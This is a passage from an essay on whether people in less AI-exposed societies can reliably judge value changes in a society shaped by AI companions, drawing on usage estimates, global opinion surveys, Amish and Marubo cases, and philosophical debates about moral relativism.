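| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

"Western" is a poor stand-in for "exposed". The United States ranks only 21st, and even in the Global North about 71% of working-age people did not use these tools in the latest quarter. Many of the less exposed people A might consult live in the same country as the heavy users, although they would have more second-hand exposure than people abroad.

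Nobody counts AI users directly, so Misra and colleagues at Microsoft estimate their number in each country from Windows computers whose owners let the company collect diagnostic data. They calculate what share of people active for at least 90 minutes in a month visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.ai. They multiply this share by an estimate of how many people in the country have a computer or tablet. To include phone users, they scale the result up using the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtract an estimate of the people counted twice. Where few Windows users share their data, they blend the country's figure with the world average.

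The list of services does not include social media feeds, so the estimate does not measure exposure through them. It also assumes that people use AI on phones much as they do on computers. This assumption is less safe in poor countries, where a phone is often the only device people have.

The estimate is least reliable for the least exposed populations. If Microsoft has too little data on a country, Misra and colleagues give it the average for its region, so Malawi, Mozambique, Angola and Madagascar all have the same figure, 8.91%. In a 2026 Gallup poll, only 3% of Malawian adults said they had ever tried an AI tool. Dividing a regional average by the small share of a country's people who are online gives even odder results, such as 55% of internet users in Burundi using AI, compared with 46% in Norway.

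Misra and colleagues have better data for 15 other countries with very low internet access. On average, 9% of working-age people there used AI, compared with 17% across the full set of 111 countries. But among those who were online, 23% used it, slightly above the 20% in better-connected countries. In Zambia, 12% used AI overall, and 34% of people with internet access did. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is access rather than lack of interest.

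People already online in Zambia are probably richer and more curious about technology than those who aren't, so the next people to connect may take up AI more slowly. Still, most people without AI have never turned it down. If they called A's change a loss, they would not be speaking as people who had considered that way of life and chosen another.

### Why disagreement may have little to do with AI

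Suppose a poll found that 70% of people without access to AI thought that A had changed for the worse, compared with 40% of people in heavy-using countries. This gap would not by itself show that AI had dulled the heavy users' judgement, because the two groups differ in many other ways. AI use correlates strongly with national income (0.83 in the data of Misra and colleagues). People without access are also more likely to live in the countryside, to have left school early and to be religious, and any of these differences could explain why more of them disapprove. Schooling alone is associated with large differences in values.

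This is a selection problem, because whatever determined who has AI may also have determined what people think. A religious villager's complaint that A's old people die alone may still be sound. But if people in that village already disapproved of A's family life before AI companions arrived, their disapproval today is not evidence that A's values have drifted.

The problem is worse with abstainers, because a community that bans a technology consists of people who disapproved of it, or whose parents did. Members who cannot live with the ban tend to leave, so a later poll reaches only those who stayed. For example, about 85% of Amish children eventually join the church, and the other 15% would presumably give different answers about technology.

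Economists can reduce this problem for people who simply lack access. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, used Gallup interviews with about 840,000 people in 116 countries to compare how opinion changed in regions that got mobile internet at different times between 2008 and 2017. Regions that connected early may differ from the others, so the study also used differences in how often lightning strikes. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow network construction, but there is little reason to expect them to affect opinions of government in any other way. Approval of governments fell as mobile internet spread, but only where the state did not censor the internet.

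Researchers could study AI curation similarly, by asking people about friendship, privacy or family before and after their district gained access. If values in the newly connected places moved towards A's while values in similar unconnected places did not change, exposure would be a much more likely cause. This would help to establish that A had drifted, but not whether the drift was a loss.

### What people in different countries think of AI

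The best-known surveys measure something simpler, how people feel about AI. Gallup is running the largest of these with Microsoft. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, presents results for the first 37 of more than 140 planned countries. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports a sample of about 1,000 people per country, interviewed between April and July, with India still to come.

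*Gallup Poll Shows Gap Between Mass Use of AI and Fear* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in the median country, 81% of adults had heard of AI tools and 43% had tried one. In Singapore, 96% had heard of them, 79% had tried one and 46% used them every day. In Malawi, the figures were 12%, 3% and 1%.

Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were Egypt, Palestine and the United States. In the United States, 74% of adults who knew of AI said it worried them, the highest share of the 37. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta followed, with between 57% and 67%. On average, 29% of people in these seven rich Western countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries.

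People in many less exposed countries are more hopeful about AI than people in the West, where AI use is heavy. This is the opposite of what readers might expect from the story of A and B. But heavy users aren't always more worried. Begeek lists Singapore among the most optimistic countries, although few places use AI more.

Within countries, the pattern reverses. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI. In Canada, the figures were 54%, 72% and 69%. Less frequent users were the most worried group in both countries. Some of them may have tried AI, disliked it and cut back, like the people who stop using AI companions.

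Diego-Rosell told 404 Media that Gallup does not know whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who were already comfortable with it use it more (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Only the first explanation would support the idea that exposure produces approval.

*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a 25-country survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found a similar split. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults, by phone or face to face in most places. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest, at around half of adults, in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, although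 South Koreans use AI more than Americans do. Within countries, concern was more common among older people, women, people with less education and people who went online less.

Pew has since repeated the survey in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) again finds concern most widespread in high-income countries.

Americans have not grown fonder of AI as they have used it more, but greater use does not seem to have steadily alarmed them either. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Since then, use has kept growing and concern has stayed about level.

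### Who is missing from the surveys

Gallup asks people how they feel about AI only if they have heard of it, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. This is sensible, but in Malawi it leaves about 120 people out of 1,000, who are likely to be the best connected and best educated. The results on attitudes therefore exclude the 88% who have not heard of AI and would make the most independent judges of a society like A.

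Online surveys tend to miss people who are less exposed to AI. The polling company Ipsos, which interviews people mainly online, warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia, India and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. These results describe the public reasonably well in rich countries, but in poorer ones they mostly describe people who already use feeds and chatbots.

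The same limitation affects a much-quoted contrast in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. In the 2025 edition, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. These numbers come from Ipsos, so citing both the AI Index and Ipsos counts one survey twice. The survey shows that Indonesians with an internet connection are enthusiastic, but not what Indonesians without one think.

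Pew's interviews avoid much of this problem because they reach people who are offline. A different problem is that fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI.

### An opinion of AI is not a verdict on another society

A Malawian who hopes AI will help diagnose malaria has not said whether people in Singapore have become too attached to their chatbots. An American who worries about AI may be thinking of jobs and be content with a life full of AI companions. Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain before finalising them. Lau and Nugroho report that most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out things like search. Several wanted to answer differently for themselves and for others. One British participant, for example, was not worried personally but was worried about jobs for people early in their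 careers.

Gallup's survey covers awareness and use of AI, trust in it, feelings about it, and its expected effects on the respondent's own life and country. Pew and Ipsos also ask about AI itself. No published survey appears to ask people in less exposed countries whether the values of societies that use AI heavily have changed for the worse.

Pollsters have asked people about other societies before. In 2006, Pew asked people in Muslim and Western countries whether they associated one another with traits such as selfishness, immorality and generosity. In 2007, it asked people in dozens of countries whether it was good or bad that American ideas and customs were spreading there. In most countries, more people said it was bad than good, although many of them enjoyed American films and music.

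So people are willing to answer such questions, and they can like a society's products while disapproving of its way of life. But the question about customs was about change in respondents' own countries, and the question about traits probably collected the same sort of stereotypes as the studies of national character. Neither question gave respondents measured facts about the society they were judging.

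Until a survey does that, the opinion data support only a limited inference. They give no reason to assume that less exposed people would side with B, and the existing figures suggest that many might be interested in buying A's companions.

### Communities that abstain by rule

Haredi communities show why a group's label is a poor guide to its exposure. Their rabbis have campaigned against the open internet for decades. In Israel, a rabbinical committee certifies "kosher" phones that cannot go online, and in 2012 tens of thousands of Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear about the dangers of the web. Yet surveys by the Israel Democracy Institute in the early 2020s found that roughly two thirds of Haredi adults in Israel used the internet, many with filters.

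Some groups have ruled on AI specifically. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State forbade their followers to use it in any form, even by phone, and called it a trap for young and old. ChatGPT had been out for only months, so nobody could yet know what years of use would do. The rabbis may turn out to be right, but their ruling, like any flat prohibition, is weak evidence about a society such as A.

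The Amish number about 400,000, mostly in the United States, and live in self-governing church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules on dress, work and technology. The baptised members meet twice a year, before communion, to confirm it and settle disagreements. Bishops and ministers have great influence, but a rule needs the members' agreement, and neighbouring districts often set different rules.

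Many Amish churches let members try a new technology before ruling on it. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who visited Amish communities for *What Technology Wants* (2010), writes that someone keen on a new device asks the bishop for permission to try it. The bishop agrees, on the understanding that the person will give it up if the church decides it is harming the family or the neighbours. Everyone then watches what happens. The trial may last years and end in full acceptance, a ban or a compromise.

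Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had phones at home in the early twentieth century, until the church told them to remove the phones around 1910. By one account, the reason was gossip on a shared line. Later, as a compromise, several families would share a phone in a small shed at the end of a lane, where they could call a doctor or a customer without calls interrupting supper. In a 1999 *Wired* article by Howard Rheingold, an Amish interviewee said the community cared about "what kind of person you become when you use it".

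That is very close to the question about A, and the Amish have long answered it both ways. Various churches have accepted gas refrigerators, tools driven by compressed air, solar panels and, in parts of Ohio, electric bicycles. They have mostly refused televisions, and most forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's. This record could show how much weight to give a rejection from them.

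The differences between districts also help control for selection effects. Two neighbouring churches share a religion, a dialect and similar incomes. If one allows smartphones for business and the other doesn't, and visits between families decline only in the first, religion and income are unlikely to explain the decline. The comparison is still imperfect, because a district that allows smartphones may have been less strict to begin with.

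As judges of A, the Amish have two weaknesses. They look for effects on humility, family and separation from the wider world, so they might reject something that harmed none of the things A's members care about. They are also less isolated than they appear. Lindsay Ems's *Virtually Amish* (2022) describes business owners who work with digital technology through restricted devices and outside helpers. Some Amish may also gain access to AI without their church deciding to allow it. In December 2024, OpenAI opened a number that let callers in the United States talk to ChatGPT from any telephone, including a landline, so a church that already allowed phones in sheds also allowed access to ChatGPT unless it made a new rule.

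### The Marubo and the satellite internet

The Marubo, a people of about 2,000 in the Javari Valley in western Brazil, show what can happen when a population without internet access gets it quickly. They have dealt with outsiders since the rubber boom of the nineteenth century, though several other groups in the same territory avoid contact. In September 2023, antennas for the satellite internet service Starlink reached Marubo villages. An American donor had paid for the antennas, and a Marubo leader, Enoque Marubo, had pressed for them.

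Jack Nicas of the *New York Times* visited about seven months later and published "The Internet's Final Frontier" in June 2024. Villagers told him of clear benefits. They could call for help after a snakebite, talk to relatives in distant towns and coordinate with other villages. They also complained that teenagers stared at their phones, that they had encountered strangers and scams online, and that people were neglecting hunting and planting. Alfredo Marubo, who leads an association of villages and was the sharpest critic, feared that the young would stop learning traditions that elders pass on by word of mouth. He also said that young men had been sharing pornographic videos in group chats. Leaders had already limited internet access to two hours in the morning and five in the evening, except on Sunday, when it was available all day.

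Tsainama Marubo, 73, told Nicas that the young had become lazy and were learning the ways of white people, but then asked him not to take the internet away. A survey that made her choose between "better" and "worse" would have missed part of her view.

Her testimony is valuable because she remembered life before the connection well and had used it for only a few months. She was also an insider judging her own society's change while most of its members still had their old values to compare it with. People in A could have made the same comparison in the first year of their companions. But the connection had brought the Marubo mainly messaging and social media, so their experience provides evidence about feeds and phones but hardly any about chatbots.

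Websites around the world then picked out the article's remark about pornography and claimed that a remote tribe had become addicted to it. Enoque Marubo called this false and prejudiced. Nicas wrote in a second article that the Marubo were not addicted to pornography and that he had never reported this in his first. In May 2025, the Marubo sued the *New York Times*, TMZ and Yahoo for defamation in a Los Angeles court, asking for at least $180 million. They argued that the original article had itself portrayed them as unable to cope with the internet, which the newspaper denied.

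The outsiders in this case were the millions of readers who had never been near the Javari Valley and concluded that the internet had ruined the Marubo. They were independent of the Marubo in every relevant way, but their opinion was worth almost nothing because nearly all of them got it from the same few headlines.

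## Relativist objections and the standard for calling a change a loss

The readers who decided that the internet had ruined the Marubo had their facts wrong, but even outsiders with all the facts would need a standard for what counts as ruin. Premise 4 is that people in B have a standard by which they can call the change in A a loss. Relativists either deny this or accept it only in a limited sense.

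The sociologist Steven Lukes (2012), in *Relativism Cognitive and Moral*, starts from Blaise Pascal's complaint that what is true on one side of the Pyrenees is an error on the other. Lukes asks whether anyone struck by this must accept more than the fact that cultures vary. If relativism claims only that fact, it does not threaten premise 4.

### Three claims that people call relativism

People use "relativism" for at least three claims: that the morals of societies differ, that a moral judgement is true only relative to some society's standards, and that nobody ought to judge other societies. The second claim does not follow from the first, nor the third from the second, though people often argue as if they did.

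Fricker's *Styles of Moral Relativism* (2013) opens with a story from Herodotus. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' dead bodies, and they said no money would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what payment they would accept to burn them instead, and they cried out in horror. Although their customs were very different, both groups seem to have been horrified for the same reason, that someone was asking them to dishonour their parents.

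Gilbert Harman, a leading defender of moral relativism, gives a more everyday case in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, yet both may be subject to the same principle, to drive on the side that law and custom require.

Some moral differences probably go deeper than this. But disagreement doesn't show that a question has no right answer, any more than old disputes about the cause of cholera showed that it had no cause. Fricker points out that people who infer relative truth from moral differences assume that relativity best explains them. Harman came to argue that it does. On his view, moral diversity is evidence for relativism, but evidence can be outweighed.

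People can also overestimate moral diversity by inferring a society's morals from what some of its members do. Midgley takes her title from *tsujigiri*, the practice by which a samurai tested a new sword on a chance passer-by. Fricker, following the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, doubts that the passers-by or their families approved. Someone who concludes that the killing was right in medieval Japan has treated the samurai's morality as the whole society's. Similarly, most people in A may be glad of their companions while grandparents whose families no longer visit think the change terrible. "A's values" would then mean the majority's values, and the grandparents could criticise the change from within A.

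If moral truth is relative to a society, so is the truth of the rule that nobody should judge other societies. If B's morals require people to speak up when their neighbours neglect a dying parent, the relativist has to say that people in B ought to speak up. The philosopher Bernard Williams calls relativism "the anthropologist's heresy" in *Interlude* (2013), a reissued chapter from 1972. He attacks a version he calls "vulgar relativism", which uses the theory that no moral rule applies to everybody to defend a ban on judging that applies to everybody.

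Harman agrees that this version of relativism is incoherent, but he complains that critics define relativism this way, refute it, and think they have finished. His own version needs a separate answer. A person can also accept the ban on judging without being a relativist, since someone who believes in universal moral truths may still think it rude or dangerous to lecture foreigners about them.

### The anthropologists' case against judging

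The best-known statement of the relativist position is the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), written to advise the United Nations as it drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The statement asked how such a declaration could apply to all human beings without simply stating the values of Western Europe and America. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote it, and it appeared under the name of the Association's executive board. The Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that he wrote it in a personal capacity.

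Herskovits set out three principles. The first is that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. The second is that nobody has discovered a technique for evaluating cultures qualitatively. The third is that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration would not apply to humanity as a whole to the extent that it was based on one culture's moral code.

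Pomona College's teaching handout *Anthropologists and moral relativism* identifies three arguments in the text. One is that leaving cultures alone best serves individual freedom, which it treats as a universal value. Another is a political argument that any barrier against Europeans is welcome because they have treated other peoples so badly. The only relativist argument is the third, that each culture has its own moral standards and should define its members' rights accordingly.

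The political argument had great force in 1947, when European states still ruled much of Africa and Asia. It gives A much less protection. If A is a rich country with many AI products and B is a poor one with few, B is unlikely to impose its way of life on A.

The principle about technique is weaker than it looks, because if nobody can rank cultures, nobody knows whether A's new life is worse than its old one or just as good. Herskovits adds that all existing ways of life have passed the test of survival, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that test.

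Herskovits's account of how people acquire values also undermines any attempt to use the Statement to defend A. He says that custom shapes people's values so subtly that only considerable training makes them aware of it, so everyone becomes convinced that their own way of life is best. This is Sahoo's reflexivity problem, described eighty years earlier, and it makes A's approval as suspect as B's disapproval.

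Midgley answers the ban on judging other cultures, which she calls "moral isolationism", by asking what else it would forbid. If a barrier stops us judging the samurai, it should also stop other peoples judging us, yet those who believe in it are often delighted when a visitor condemns the West. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* (Brown 2008) quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on this habit, describing his colleague as a "critic at home and conformist elsewhere". A barrier would also block praise, which is worthless unless the person giving it has some understanding and could have found fault. People in A who wanted to silence B would therefore have to give up the compliments of foreign admirers too. They would also find it harder to assess themselves, since people judge their own society by comparing it with others.

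She also noticed that when someone calls the samurai brutal, an objector who says outsiders cannot judge usually goes on to explain the samurai's ideals of discipline and devotion, and perhaps suggests that the victims consented. The objector is trying to replace an unfavourable judgement with a favourable one, which works only if the critic already values discipline, devotion or consent. A defender of A would probably do the same and tell people in B that companions comfort the lonely and never lose patience. People in B can understand this because they also value comfort and patience.

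Midgley's argument is very effective against someone who bans all judgement across cultures. It doesn't refute a relativist who allows such judgements but holds that each is true only by the standards of the person making it.

The anthropologists later gave up the ban. In June 1999, members of the American Anthropological Association adopted its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which accepts a duty to "protest and oppose" when any society denies people the chance to realise their capacity for culture. The 2020 statement reaffirms this and says that differences over rights should lead to "mutual monitoring". According to Brown, few anthropologists still hold the full doctrine of the 1940s. He recommends keeping relativism as a rule of thumb that makes researchers pay attention to views that challenge their assumptions.

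A vote cannot settle a philosophical question, and the 1999 text would help B less than B might hope. It protects people's right to change the form of their own lives as long as they do not diminish others' capacity to do the same. Adults in A who take up companions are exercising that right. B would have a clearer case if children in A were growing up unable to live in any other way.

### What passengers on different trains can see

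Lévi-Strauss thought that even well-meaning observers were likely to misjudge societies unlike their own. In *Race et Histoire* (1952), a pamphlet for UNESCO's campaign against racism, he compares members of a culture to passengers on a train. How fast another train seems to be moving depends on the direction and speed of their own. From birth, people absorb value judgements, motives and interests from those around them and carry this frame of reference wherever they go.

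To a passenger, a train running alongside in the same direction seems almost still, while one going the other way seems to rush past. He points out that the reverse is true of cultures. A society developing in the observer's own direction seems active, and one developing in another direction seems to stand still.

He explains this in terms of information instead of speed. A passenger can count the people in a carriage that keeps pace with theirs, and even study their faces, but a train going another way is a blur. So when a culture seems stagnant, observers should ask whether they don't know what its members are trying to do, and whether its members may see them as stagnant too.

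His example from within a single society is old people. They tend to think that history happened in their youth and that nothing much, or nothing good, happens now, while their grandchildren live through the same years with enthusiasm. This makes A's older members less reliable as witnesses. They remember life before the companions, but they might have complained about the young anyway. Researchers could check this by asking old people in B about the young there. If they complain just as bitterly, the complaints in A are poor evidence about the companions' effects.

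The train comparison is mainly about what observers can know, so it bears on premise 3 at least as much as on premise 4. It suggests that people in B should be good at noticing what A has given up, because B resembles A as it was twenty years ago. They would be much worse at noticing anything valuable that A has developed since, such as new kinds of conversation or honesty, because they would not know what to look for. Their reports of losses would therefore deserve more trust than their failure to report gains.

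An analogy from physics also supports B. Passengers on different trains disagree about the speed of a third train, but if their own trains keep a steady speed and direction, they agree about whether the third has changed its speed or direction. Similarly, observers with different values could agree that A has changed course without agreeing about where it should be going. They would go wrong only if their own societies were changing course as well.

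### Judgements that depend on shared motives

Harman's relativism concerns what moral sentences mean. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, Harman (2015) argues that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. Saying that someone ought to do something, he says, makes sense only in relation to such an agreement, just as calling a dog large makes sense only in comparison with certain other dogs.

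Harman illustrates this with a contented employee of a firm called Murder, Inc., which raised him from childhood to respect its "family" and despise everyone else. He is assigned to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the man ought not to do it, because that would imply that he has some reason not to, and nothing he cares about gives him one. People can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

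Harman calls judgements about what a person ought to have done "inner judgements". He gives them four parts:

Ought(agent, act, considerations, motives)

On this analysis, the sentence means roughly that the best reasons support that act over any other, given the agent's motives and the relevant considerations. Speakers rarely mention the motives because they normally assume that the agent and the listeners share them. If people in A no longer care at all about keeping human friends, people in B cannot properly say that A's members ought to have kept them.

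However, Harman doesn't extend the thesis to judgements that an institution is unjust or that a situation is bad. He would not say that it was wrong *of* the killer to shoot Ortcutt, but he would say that it is terrible that such killings happen. "The change in A is a loss" is also a judgement about a situation and blames nobody, so Harman's argument about inner judgements doesn't affect premise 4.

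The argument is disputable even for the judgements it covers. Harman applies it to Hitler, whom he considers certainly evil but beyond the reach of inner judgements. Fricker finds this absurd, because a morality that cannot condemn evil people for what they do is hardly a morality. She would ask instead whether the relevant moral ideas were available in the person's society, even if that person did not care about them. By her test, it might make sense to say that a sixty-year-old in A ought to have kept up with old friends, but less sense to say it of a twenty-year-old who had never seen anyone do so.

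A broader relativism would also apply to the word "loss". In his 1978 paper, Harman separates several doctrines that can be held independently. People in A and B might have different basic duties, so that visiting the sick was required in B but optional in A. This would not affect premise 4, because a society can lose something valuable even if no one fails in a duty.

Two conflicting verdicts on the same change might instead both be fully correct. This is hard to state without contradiction, because calling a judgement correct normally means agreeing with it. Someone who calls both verdicts correct seems to be saying that the change is a loss and that it isn't.

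The most relevant relativist doctrine holds that moral words implicitly refer to a set of standards. George can be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and nobody can say whether he is tall without some comparison. Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, makes the same point about motion, which exists only in relation to some background. On this view, people in B who say "loss" would mean loss by B's standards, and people in A who say "good" would mean good by A's standards.

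This removes the contradiction, but also the disagreement. The philosopher Charles Stevenson objected that such a theory turns real moral disputes into pseudo-disputes, and Harman takes the objection seriously. The same problem is the most serious relativist threat to the proposal to consult outsiders. If B called the change a loss, A could agree that it was one by B's standards without learning anything about itself. To avoid this, people in B would have to say which standard they mean and why A should care about it.

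### Three standards for "loss"

When people in an outside culture, B, call a change in an AI-shaped society, A, a loss, they could be judging it by A's earlier values, B's values, or values that A and B both hold now. Suppose careful research has established four facts about A over the past twenty years. Adults now meet a friend once a month instead of once a week. The number of people who say they are lonely has halved. Many more people die with only a companion app beside them, although most of them had asked for a relative. Teenagers have become worse at settling quarrels, and they regret this.

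| Change in A | By A's earlier values | By B's values | By values both hold now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults see friends less | Loss | Loss | No verdict, because A no longer minds |
| Fewer people say they are lonely | Gain | No gain, because B thinks the comfort is false | Unsettled, because B does not count comfort from a machine |
| More people die with only an app, against their wishes | Loss | Loss | Loss |
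| Teenagers settle fewer quarrels and regret it | Loss | Loss | Loss |

A relativist can accept a verdict based on A's earlier values, because it only compares A's present life with what people in A used to care about. Harman's own theory allows for such statements. His example is someone who says that, as a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek, and then proposes to hit back. The speaker applies Christian morality without sharing it. People in B could likewise tell A that it has lost something by the standards it held when it bought its first companions.

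By this standard, B is reporting a fact, and A can check the report. Surveys, letters and films from twenty years ago would show what people in A thought about friendship and death. Researchers could measure B's reliability by asking people there to guess the answers that people in A gave in those surveys. B would need a separate track record for each meaning of "loss", and the one for this standard would be the easiest to get.

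The drawback of judging a change in basic values by a society's old values is that the change nearly always looks bad. The end of slavery was a loss by the standards of slave owners. But a society's old values rarely all support the same judgment. The American Anthropological Association remarked in 1947 that slave owners had written the American Declaration of Independence. They proclaimed that all men were created equal, a value that condemned their own slaveholding, and opponents of slavery used it against them.

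The 1947 Statement relies on this possibility in discussing states that oppress their citizens or conquer weaker peoples. It says that critics may appeal to such a people's "underlying cultural values" to restrain them. The course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) treat this passage as an example of how hard it is to stay true to one's own values while refusing to judge. But the passage is a sensible description of how criticism can work without a universal standard.

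Earlier values also include views about how values ought to change. People in A twenty years ago might have accepted that their grandchildren would think differently about friendship after arguing about it. They would probably have been less happy if the change came about because a company had adjusted its software to keep their grandchildren talking. Applying this standard fairly means considering what people in A would have thought back then about both the new way of life and how it came about.

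**B's values.** When B judges A by B's values, people in A learn much more about B than about themselves. They can accept the verdict as a description of B and carry on as before. Lévi-Strauss tells of villagers in eastern Brazil who had adopted the ethnographer Curt Nimuendajú. Whenever he returned from a stay in the towns, they wept with pity, thinking how he must have suffered away from the only place where life was worth living. Their grief was sincere and, by their own standards, correct, but he could learn much more from it about the village than about the towns.

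The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought a rival's standards could carry more weight than this. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he agrees with relativists that nobody can judge between moral traditions from a neutral position outside them. But he argues that a person can learn a rival tradition as a "second first language", by living in it and using it as children use the language they grow up with, rather than by translating each phrase. His example is a city in Northern Ireland. Its Irish name, Doire Columcille, refers to the oak grove of Saint Columba, while its English name, Londonderry, comes from a seventeenth-century settlement and implies that the settlement was legitimate. Someone fluent in both languages knows that neither name is a translation of the other.

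Such a person may also see that one tradition can solve a problem the other cannot. A tradition sometimes fails by its own standards, when its adherents keep running into questions that they can neither answer nor drop. If a rival tradition can explain both the problem and why they got stuck on it, they have reason to learn from the rival.

The problem in A might be that people want AI companionship more while liking it less, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If people in A believe that whatever they choose must be good for them, this pattern would baffle them. B might have an old and detailed understanding of the difference between craving someone's company and enjoying it. If that understanding makes sense of what people in A feel, they could accept it without first accepting B's religion or its dislike of machines.

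MacIntyre's route depends on people in A noticing a problem, and a thoroughly contented society would have none to explain. The route also needs people fluent in both ways of life, and they may already have picked up A's tastes. But these people can give reasons for their verdicts, and others in A can examine those reasons regardless of where the critics' tastes came from.

The most persuasive standard is **values that A and B both hold now**, because people in A cannot dismiss a verdict that rests on something they care about themselves. Midgley's imaginary defender of the samurai relied on this standard without noticing. B's judgment is also useful here, since people in A can hold a value and not notice that they have stopped living by it. A family in A may sincerely believe that the dying should have the company they want, and not realise how often hospitals now offer an app instead.

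Agreement on a general value may not settle a particular case, as the row on loneliness shows. Human rights law, which the anthropologists now take as their starting point, lists values that most governments have endorsed. But it covers matters such as life, liberty, work, education and health, and almost nobody thinks there is a human right to have friends.

The deeper weakness is that this standard applies to fewer things as A's values change. Once people in A stop caring whether they see their friends, A and B no longer both value friendship, so its decline stops counting as a loss. Judges using the standard can detect that A is failing at something it still wants, but not that A has stopped wanting something it would have been better to go on wanting, which is the kind of change that made outside judges seem necessary.

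The most useful standard for B is therefore probably the set of values it shares with the earlier A. A once held these values, so B is not imposing them, and people in B understand what it takes to honour them because they still live by them. Whether A should want them back is a separate question, and a relativist would say that A's present members can answer it only by their present values.

### Whether A's past is a foreign culture

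People in A can reply that the A of twenty years ago is another culture, with no more authority over them than B has. Herskovits would have sympathised, since he observed that what one society considers a right may seem antisocial to another people, or to the same people in a different period of their history.

Midgley's argument shows that this rejoinder also rules out claims of improvement. If people in A cannot judge their present life by the standards of their past, they cannot judge their past by their present standards either. They can say only that they like their new life. A society that wanted to call its companions progress would have to accept being judged by its past standards too.

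It would also weaken A's claim to know best what its earlier values were. If earlier A is now foreign to everyone, the best guide to it is whoever resembles it most, and that may be someone in B who still meets a friend every week. When a farmer in B explains why people once drove for hours to sit with a dying neighbour, young people in A may be learning how their own grandparents thought.

The claim of foreignness is also mostly false after only twenty years. Everyone in A over 38 was an adult when the change began. They made promises, married and wrote wills under the old values, and they don't usually regard their younger selves as foreigners whose promises bind nobody. A woman of sixty who once vowed never to let her sister die alone cannot dismiss the vow as another culture's custom. She can say she has changed her mind, but then it is fair to ask what caused the change.

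The rejoinder gets stronger as people die and others who never held the old values replace them. After a century, nobody in A would have given up anything personally, so someone might say that one culture had replaced another and no loss had occurred. But the same would be true of a people whose language died out over four generations, and many would still call that a loss. They mean that something valuable has gone from the world, which can be true even if no single person once had it and now misses it.

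### If A can no longer go back

Williams was a relativist who thought carefully about distance in time. His "relativism of distance" depends on whether one group could actually adopt another's way of life. Fricker explains that if it could, the two outlooks are in "real confrontation", and otherwise the confrontation is only "notional". No one today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai. Williams thought there was little point in calling such lives good or bad, because those words are mainly for helping people decide how to live.

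Unlike Harman's relativism, this is a claim about when appraisal is appropriate, and it allows A and B to appraise each other. Williams held that all confrontations between modern cultures are real ones, because no living society is out of reach of the others. People in A could learn to live as people in B do, and many people in B could buy a companion now. Each side can therefore use the other's judgement.

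The test has more surprising results when the option is about to disappear. Suppose people in A could still return to their old life this year, because they have friends to ring, places to meet them and the habit of putting up with other people. In forty years, most people in A will never have kept a friend, and the places will have closed. On Williams's view, it makes sense to ask now whether the old life was better, but it may make little sense later. A would therefore have good reason to consult B early, while the answer could still affect what people do.

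If people in later A could no longer return to the old way of life, that would not show that the change had been good. Their confrontation with that life would be notional, so they would have no use for judging whether giving up friendship was a gain or a loss. Their confrontation with B, however, might still be real. As long as B exists and people from A could learn to live there, a foreign version of the old life remains available, and whether the change was a loss remains an open question.

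The test is somewhat perverse, because a change can escape it by destroying the alternative. A company that made it impossible for people to go back would also have made it pointless to criticise the change. Williams partly avoids this result, because he thought people could apply the idea of injustice even across a notional gap. If the company had deliberately made children unable to do without its product, later generations could still call that unjust, but they would find it harder to say that the children had missed something good.

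Fricker has two objections that help here. Past outlooks are so hard to revive in full that the test would rule out appraising almost any past society, which Williams did not intend. People also appraise the past for reasons other than choosing how to live, such as making sense of it. A historian in later A who called the end of friendship a loss would help readers understand what had happened, even if none of them could reverse it.

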